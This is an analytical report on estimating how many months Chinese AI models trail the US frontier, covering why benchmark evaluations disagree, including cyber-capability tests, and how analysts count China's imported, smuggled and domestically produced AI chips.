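Kimi K3 shows how far estimates can diverge even when one person makes them all. In July 2026, soon after K3's release, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* gave these figures for it:

| Scale and method | Direction | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, neighbouring models | Backward | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | Backward | 2.9 |
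| ECI, neighbouring models | Backward | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, trend lines | Backward | 6.1 |
| ECI, Moonshot's own trend to Claude Mythos Preview | Forward | 8.6 |
| ECI, China's trend to Claude Mythos Preview | Forward | 11 |

The lowest figures come from the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. K3 ranked third on it, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5, which scored higher than K3, had been released 1.2 months earlier, and Opus 4.8, which scored lower, 1.6 months earlier. Interpolating between them gives a central estimate of about one and a half months.

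On the ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which were 5.3 and 4.4 months old. The two indexes differ because they reward different skills. Tests of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks step by step) and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which the analyst regards as a measure of everyday usefulness. The ECI takes more account of how hard each benchmark is. The gap varies by skill, so a single figure for "AI" is an average. K3 was level with Fable 5 at speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that UK AISI found two earlier Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

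The choice between neighbouring models and trend lines makes a smaller difference. Neighbouring models show what has happened, but the estimate jumps because companies release models at irregular intervals. Trend lines smooth out the jumps and show whether the gap is growing, but they also smooth out real breakthroughs. The analyst preferred trend lines but acknowledged that they might underrate K3 if it marked the start of faster Chinese progress.

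Trend lines can also mislead when they extend past the data. Epoch AI's line for the frontier reaches about 165 at the start of September 2026, but the best American model in its scores was still Fable 5, at 162.5. K3 was nearly eight points behind the line but only about five behind the best released model. If American companies were holding back stronger models, the line may have been closer to their true position.

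### Looking forward instead of back

The two largest figures in the table estimate how long Chinese developers will take to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. Anthropic had scored the model only on its own version of the ECI, so the analyst converted that score to the ordinary scale and got 161. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, which is 11 months after the launch. Uncertainty in the trend alone widens the estimate to a range of about nine to 14 months.

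Forward- and backward-looking gaps would be equal if both countries improved at the same steady rate. They differ when the rates differ:

- backward-looking gap = points behind ÷ the leader's rate of progress
- forward-looking gap = points behind ÷ the follower's rate of progress

Suppose a follower is seven points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year. The leader was at the follower's level six months ago. If the follower gains only 10.5 points a year, it will need eight months to reach the leader's present level. In the July analysis, the Chinese line on the ECI was flatter than the American one, so the gap was longer measured forward in this way than measured backward, and the lines never met. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same analyst's lines showed China overtaking the United States in late 2027. A forecast of the race from benchmark trends can therefore depend on which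 index is used.

The time remaining also depends on the starting date. The analyst counted the 11 months from the launch of Mythos Preview in April, but less than eight months were left when K3 came out in July. An official who wanted to know in mid-July how long a pause could last would have needed the shorter figure. Moonshot's own trend reaches 161 on December 23, 2026, which left only about five months.

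These estimates all also use release dates, since outsiders rarely know when a model was finished. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, and counting from that date instead of the launch would add six weeks to the forward-looking gap. The analyst suggests that American companies also test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which might hide another month of their lead. Chinese companies may hold models back as well, so the correction could be smaller.

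Scores can change after an analyst has used them. The July figures relied on a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3, which Epoch AI had revised to 157.3 by September. The gap barely changed, because new results had moved many American scores too. Fable 5 went from 160 to 162.5, and K3 stayed between the same two OpenAI models. At 14 points a year, comparing K3's new score with the old American scores would have wrongly cut a month and a half from the gap. Analysts should therefore take both countries' scores from the same edition of an index.

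### Why a gap of 2.7% means very little

The 2.7% gap between American and Chinese models that The Next Web reported comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the index described the gap as "effectively closed". However, differences in model capability can't be meaningfully expressed as percentages.

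The 2.7% gap is calculated from ratings on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In March 2026 the best American model had a rating of 1503 and the best Chinese one 1464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, and their zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,400, the percentage gap would rise to 61%. Voters' preferences would be the same in all three cases. Calling a 20°C day twice as warm as a 10°C day has the same problem, because the ratio is different in Fahrenheit.

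On a scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds, a 39-point lead gives the American model odds of 10^(39/400), or 1.25, against the Chinese one, so it would win about 56% of their comparisons. That is a small lead, so Stanford was right that the two were close on this measure. But the measure is how much people like the answers. Two models that both answer an everyday question well will split the votes, even if one of them is much better at difficult research. The rating difference also can't be converted into months without the date on which an American model first reached 1464.

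Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, also reports the gap as a percentage. Its figure fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It had averaged between 10% and 15% over the previous year. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the figure fell again, to about 3%, the lowest on record.

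A shrinking percentage gap between test scores may show that Chinese models are catching up, but the gap can also shrink when they are not. If two countries always stay eight months apart on a test with a top score of 100%, the difference between their scores has to shrink as both approach the top, even though the follower is no closer in time. The percentage gap is most informative when the test is still hard for both sides.

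### The estimates of autumn 2026

The lowest recent estimate in months comes from Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. Zhang told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now about two to three months behind, or roughly one generation of models. This is an expert's backward-looking judgement, with no published calculation behind it. It is below the four-month minimum in Epoch AI's series to December 2025 but close to the gap the Artificial Analysis index gave for K3 in July.

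Other Chinese experts in the same article were more cautious. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, said Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign rivals in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. That fits CAISI's results, where the gap was small on easy tasks and large on hard ones. Estimates of two months and eight months may differ partly because analysts have different ideas of which tasks matter.

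The highest recent figure, the "up to nine months" in the headline of Ahmed's November article, is a forecast, so it does not show that the gap had grown from eight months in April to nine. The phrase could mean a total gap of nine months or a further delay of that length, and a further delay would be much more serious.

The reasons for expecting a wider gap were new. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on November 26 that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. A US rule that took effect on November 19, restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres, could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects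 to need a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, who may have reasons to exaggerate or understate the damage.

Delays like these directly increase a backward-looking gap. K3 was 5.3 months behind when it appeared. If no Chinese company beat it for six months, the gap would reach 11.3 months just before the next release. If none beat it for a year, the gap would reach 17.3 months. A delay at Moonshot alone would matter less, because other Chinese developers are close behind it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released in August, was within a point of K3 on the ECI. A rule that slowed all of them would have a much larger effect.

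The forward-looking gap is harder to update, because the July forecasts assumed that Chinese companies would keep improving at their old rate. Moonshot's trend had it matching Mythos Preview in December 2026, but its next major model would come in January 2027 at its usual six-month interval, or in July 2027 at a 12-month interval. Like AI Futures Project, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how far behind China would be during an American slowdown, in a forum post of December 1 titled *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes.

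## Why tests of the same model disagree

DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind, though both used real test scores. Evaluators can disagree this much because they choose different tests and run them differently, and because a model that is close to the frontier in one field may be far behind in another.

### Who chose the tests

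V4 looked level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in DeepSeek's technical report. CAISI then ran tests that the report had left out, and V4 did much worse on several of them. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by six percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a public test, but by 34 on PortBench, a program-rewriting test that CAISI wrote and keeps private.

Part of that difference arises because scores cannot exceed 100%. The gap on the private test is nearly six times as large as the gap on the public test in percentage points, but less than twice as large on CAISI's odds-based scale.

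Contamination may explain some of the rest. A test is contaminated if its questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data, and such leaks are much harder with a held-out test like PortBench. A fairer comparison uses two tests meant to measure the same skill. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark that asks models to fix real faults in software, V4 scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. The much wider gap on PortBench looks suspicious, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a similar pattern for an American model. Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified by 87% to 81%, then lost to it on PortBench by 61% to 78%. Either Anthropic's training also favoured the public test, or the two tests depend on different skills.

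V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking puzzles for which DeepSeek had not reported a score. CAISI estimated V4's score at 32%, against 71% for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's choice of which public tests to report may have contributed as much to the disagreement between tests as any leaked answers did.

Z.ai and CAISI disagreed similarly about Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then about three weeks old. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but GLM-5.2 scored only 42% on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Across all fields, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

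Developers sometimes publish results that count against them. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3, released in August, narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at detecting software flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but lost clearly (54.4% to 78.0%) at building exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. FrontierSWE, an independent ranking based on difficult software projects, supported Z.ai's claims about coding by placing GLM-5.3 second, behind Fable 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

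Self-reported results are most suspect when the gap widens once someone else picks the tests. A table in which every model scores above 90% is another warning sign, because such tests barely distinguish the models.

### Strong in one field, weak in another

Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index in July 2026, but UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it that month and found it far behind the best American models at hacking.

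One of their tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The test awards marks for 16 abilities of increasing severity. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious ability is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any command in the target program. K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models averaged 20.

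The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed pointed out, so K3 probably did less than half the work on a typical attempt. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the two strongest American models had finished it in six and seven of ten.

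Some of these results are much firmer than others. If the 41 exploit tasks were independent, a model with a 7% chance on each would fail all of them about one time in 20. K3's true rate of code execution could therefore be a few per cent, but it is very unlikely to be near the American rate of 49%. The results from ten attempts are weaker evidence. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 45%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so none of these rates would apply to a well-guarded company.

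K3's overall cyber score was less certain than the other models' scores because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run, and they had to base the score on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at general work, since Anthropic's filters block the answers a developer would need to copy hacking skills.

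An earlier Moonshot model was uneven in the same way. In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 by 93% to 92% on one set of competition mathematics, but solved only 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

Results can differ even among hacking tests. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks but nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The second weakness would also affect almost any long job outside hacking.

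A gap in one field can also close quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 three weeks after the K3 assessment, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. A forecast of Chinese hacking ability for the rest of the year based on K3's results would have been wrong within a month.

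### How the evaluator runs the test

When Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model scored 3.8%, far below the 17.5% of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Staff found in the test records that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploits it had written there received no credit. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3 then scored 52.1% and achieved code execution on seven tasks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.

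The institute could not say which of the three changes had made the difference. Its comparison with Opus 4.8 also needs care, because that model's score of 32.6% came from an earlier round of testing and the institute re-ran only the two Chinese models with the new settings.

Several evaluators have now published ExploitBench scores for the same two models:

| Evaluator | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
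| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan's institute, revised settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | 24% | not tested |
| Z.ai | not published | 54.4% |

CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 is the highest partly because CAISI gave the model three attempts at each task and counted the best one, while the Japanese institute allowed only one attempt. A model with a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts.

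The wording of the instructions also affects scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics problems, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored within two percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, so if CAISI had left out the prompt, that omission could have accounted for most of the apparent gap between the two models.

Agents also need a budget, or they could work on a task for ever. CAISI sets the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An output token counts in full, a new input token counts as 0.23, and every token the model reads, including text it has read before, adds another 0.02. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 different ones, but rereads its notes so often that it reads 20 million in total. It uses 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000, or 692,000 weighted tokens,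 out of the million that CAISI allows for a PortBench task. Rereading accounts for more than half of this. A model that works in many small steps can therefore run out of budget before one that takes a few large steps.

UK AISI says that its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to them. The Japanese case shows that the error can be much larger, although an evaluator has an obvious reason to check the records when a model scores far below its predecessor. A fault that lowered a score by only ten points might go unnoticed.

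### Criticism of CAISI and the replies

The first argument against relying on CAISI is that it is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on chips. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The former official in Just Security wants the government to use test results as grounds for restricting Chinese models. CAISI is not a neutral examiner if its scores may help to justify a ban, however careful its staff are.

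Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August about press reports that the White House had forced out two of CAISI's leaders and that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. Khanna also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship by Chinese models. If officials release only the results that suit them, the published scores could all be accurate and still give a misleading overall picture.

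Critics can object to the tests as well. Nobody outside CAISI can fully check PortBench because its tasks are private. OpenAI developed SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, two of the nine benchmarks that CAISI listed for V4. The token budgets do not account for how cheap Chinese models are. In the cyber tests, CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so it measured abilities that ordinary customers cannot use.

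CAISI has answers to several of these points. It committed to its whole suite of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the tests on which V4 did well. It ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests it set the model up properly. It also reproduced Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on two tests, and it gave all the models the same budgets. Switching off safeguards is reasonable when the aim is to measure the most a model can do, and K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the tasks.

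These answers are good but incomplete. An evaluator can commit in advance to a suite that happens to favour one side. GPQA-Diamond consists of separate multiple-choice questions, so matching DeepSeek's score on it does not prove that the software for long tasks worked. The fault in Japan affected that kind of software, and GLM-5.3 might have passed a GPQA check despite it. CAISI's defence would be stronger if it also reproduced a developer's score on a long task that requires tools.

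CAISI's record suggests that it does not simply favour American companies. In September 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but seven months later it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. It gave GLM-5.3 a higher ExploitBench score than Z.ai did, though allowing three attempts helped. Epoch AI's separate index also puts V4 about nine months behind. Critics therefore have good reason to distrust Lutnick's summary and to ask what remains unpublished, but much less reason to reject the eight-month estimate.

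### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that American laboratories, and perhaps Chinese ones, have not released. An assessor who wants to know who could build AGI first should count these models, since a company can use them for its own research long before releasing them.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of date matters. Only a limited group of outside users got it at its launch, but Fable 5, which had a similar score on Epoch AI's index, went on general release in early June. If Moonshot matched Mythos Preview on December 23, 2026, as its trend suggested in July, its gap would depend on which American date counts:

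| When the leader had the capability | Moonshot's gap |
|---|---|
| First internal use, February 24 | about 10 months |
| Limited release, April 7 | about 8.5 months |
| General release of a similar model, early June | about 6.5 months |

A hospital preparing for attacks by ordinary criminals might use the last date, because that is when access widened. A government considering a pause should use the first. But it would also need to know how long Moonshot had used its own model before release:

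real gap = public gap + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the public gap is eight months, and American companies hold their models for three months before release while Chinese companies hold theirs for one, the real gap is ten months. If both hold their models for equally long, the public gap is correct, even though every model was ready before its release date.

Release dates can also depend on politics. In June, US government restrictions took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, while Fable 5 stayed unavailable, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. An index of publicly available models would have shown the American frontier falling during those weeks, even though Anthropic still had both models.

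### Speed, cost and the number of copies

A benchmark score normally records whether a model solved a task, regardless of cost. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised rates, a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 70 attempts with V4 Pro would therefore cost as much as one with Opus.

Cheap, repeated attempts are useful if a model sometimes succeeds and the user can recognise a success. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, while one with a 30% chance has a 66% chance in three. The weaker model is therefore more useful to someone who can afford 20 attempts with it but only three with the stronger one. Repetition helps much less when a model's attempts fail for the same reason, and not at all when the model has no chance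 of success.

A model with a low price per token can also be slow or use many tokens. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 used an average of 11.3 million tokens to reach the first level of an exploit, more than either of the other models, 日本時事新聞 reported. It still cost only $3.70, about half as much as Opus 4.8. It took more than 74 hours to run through all 41 tasks, or nearly two hours a task. That would be acceptable for overnight work but might be too slow for defending a network during an attack.

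For a country, the total amount of work its models can do matters more than the price of one answer. Suppose one country can run 100,000 copies of a model and another can run a million copies of an equally good one. The models would score the same on every benchmark, but the second country could try ten times as many research ideas at once. The number of copies depends mostly on how many chips a country has and how efficiently its models use them. Analysts can't infer either from a price list, since a company may sell below cost.

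### Checks for reading a published gap

In the August letter, Khanna described Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind", citing a news article from July 23. That was a week after K3's release, when the gap was near its smallest, and the letter does not mention which tests or fields the figure covers. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the day after Khanna signed it. A reader can avoid most mistakes with such figures by checking a few things:

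- **Date and direction.** Find out when the evaluator made the estimate, and whether it looks backward or forward.
- **Unit.** Prefer months or odds to a percentage.
- **Choice of tests.** See who picked them, whether they did so before seeing the results, and whether the developer could have trained on them.
- **Field.** Check that the tests cover the ability that matters for the decision, including long tasks if those are the concern.
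- **Conditions.** Compare the number of attempts, the budgets and the safeguards. If a result looks odd, check whether the evaluator read the records.
- **Models included.** Separate public models from limited releases and internal ones.
- **Interests.** Ask who benefits from the figure, and look for a similar result from an evaluator with different interests.

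## Counting a country's AI chips

A country's chips largely determine how much work its AI models can do, but chips are harder to count than models. Analysts estimate four sources of supply for China: legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The chips in these streams differ greatly in power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. They usually divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the H100's peak speed, so two of them count as one H100. Peak speed doesn't reflect memory or software, and real performance can be much lower.

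### Legal imports

Analysts use company disclosures, industry estimates and customs records to estimate legal imports. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) estimate that China legally imported about one million Nvidia chips in 2024. Most were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules.

Counting chips or dollars can therefore be misleading. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, but they added only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, at roughly $82,000 each. In the largest smuggling case, the manufacturer's price for the same processing power was about $18,000. Smuggled chips would still have been much cheaper at double that price, which helps to explain the demand for them. However, the H20 has fast memory, so it is better at running models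 for users than its rating suggests.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines worldwide customs records with figures for domestic production. The paper finds that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The main weakness is that customs categories are broad. An analyst has to judge how many of the servers in a shipment contain AI chips, and whether they stayed in the country that imported them.

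Other sources give similar shares for the United States. IFP puts it at roughly 75%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also found 75%, with 15% for China, in a dataset of large computing clusters. A Chinese government institute put China's share of the world's computing power in June 2024 at 26%, according to The Star's *Tech war* (2024), but that figure covers computing in general, not AI chips specifically.

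### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that left the legal supply chain and the other on chips on sale in China.

The first calculation starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations remain unproven.

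Epoch AI then allows for false reports, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, as a simplified calculation shows. If three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the others reached China, the total is about 190,000 H100-equivalents, or 153,000 if the reports are 80% accurate. If investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the 153,000 becomes about 610,000, not far from Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method.

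The total would be 1.5 million if the detection rate were 10%, and 190,000 if it were 80%. Epoch AI's own interval for this method runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate could explain nearly all of the interval's width. Epoch AI's central guess of about 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. A note in the same report puts the highest detection rate at 60% instead of 80%.

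The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that each sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 chips.

This approach follows earlier work at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Sellers may exaggerate, and two of them may advertise the same chips. Epoch AI's two methods also use some of the same press reports, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

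Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, for example if one country records where goods were made and the other where they are going next. Some of these servers may also appear in the known smuggling cases, so an analyst shouldn't add them to the 660,000.

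The chip research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. Its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, if each draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server. Newer chips would provide more computing for the same power. The figure dates from December 2026, so another year of smuggling may explain part of the difference from Epoch AI's median.

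### Domestic production

An AI chip has two main parts. A logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it supply the data. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of the logic dies for the newest ones. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC's leading process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

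Memory is an even tighter limit at present. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI therefore estimates Huawei's output from the number of chips that each source of memory could support:

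| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

In the last column, an Ascend 950 counts as half an H100 and a 910C as about three quarters. The column adds up to 865,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000. Nvidia will make about 23 million H100-equivalents in the same year, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also estimated 4%, even though it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips, and it expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027.

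Forecasts of Huawei's production have been badly wrong before. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, reported a target of 400,000 Ascend chips for that year and thought actual output might be lower. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000. If Huawei's 2026 output were also double the estimate, it would still produce less than 8% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Some of this domestic production relies on foreign parts. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei depended in 2024 and 2025 on a stock of logic dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC had shipped more than two million of these dies to Huawei's shell companies. An analyst who projects Huawei's recent growth forward is assuming that it can find another such stock. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay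 at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations. SMIC's process will increase transistor density by only about 20% over that period, so most of the gain must come from using more silicon in each chip. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and a package with more parts has more ways to fail. If the plan works, the Ascend 970 will come close to the performance of Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 appeared. Huawei is also connecting up to 8,192 chips in one system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but chips that are far apart in Huawei's system have to communicate over shared links that may be congested.

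Epoch AI calculates that, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a large increase, but still no more than 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Huawei's chips are more competitive at running models for users than at training them, because serving users often depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. At likely prices of $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, though the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests and does not currently plan to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026). It had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers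 there to help, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

### Capacity rented abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could often rent time on one in another country. These chips never enter China, so smuggling estimates leave them out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't capture this use either, because it tracks who owns chips, and most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use.

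Analysts have to estimate rented capacity from cloud contracts, company accounts and data-centre operators' import records. The biggest source of error is working out who is using the chips, since import records may show only how many an operator has. For example, if American claims that Moonshot has used clusters in Thailand are right, a count of chips inside China understates the number Moonshot has had available.

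AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the new American rule on remote access. At $2 an hour per chip, that sum would rent about 240,000 H100s for three years. The price and contract length are guesses, and some of the customers may not have been Chinese. Even so, the sum suggests that rented chips are too numerous to leave out of the count.

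Because a foreign government can cut off rented capacity, an assessor should list it separately instead of adding it to the national stock.

### The export rules in December 2026

American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times in two years:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | US controls on foreign HBM take effect |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20 |
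| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restrictions, and China then limits imports of the chip itself |
| During 2026 | US officials process sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 19, 2026 | The US extends controls to remote access and to chip sales in five more countries |

The effect of loosening export controls on the H200 is uncertain. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Commerce Department's export bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. IFP counts 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made for China before it reportedly moved production capacity to newer chips for American customers. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the full batch would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents if it arrived.

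The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer's headquarters or parent company is American. The law firm adds that the rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a customer's design is exempt from the controls.

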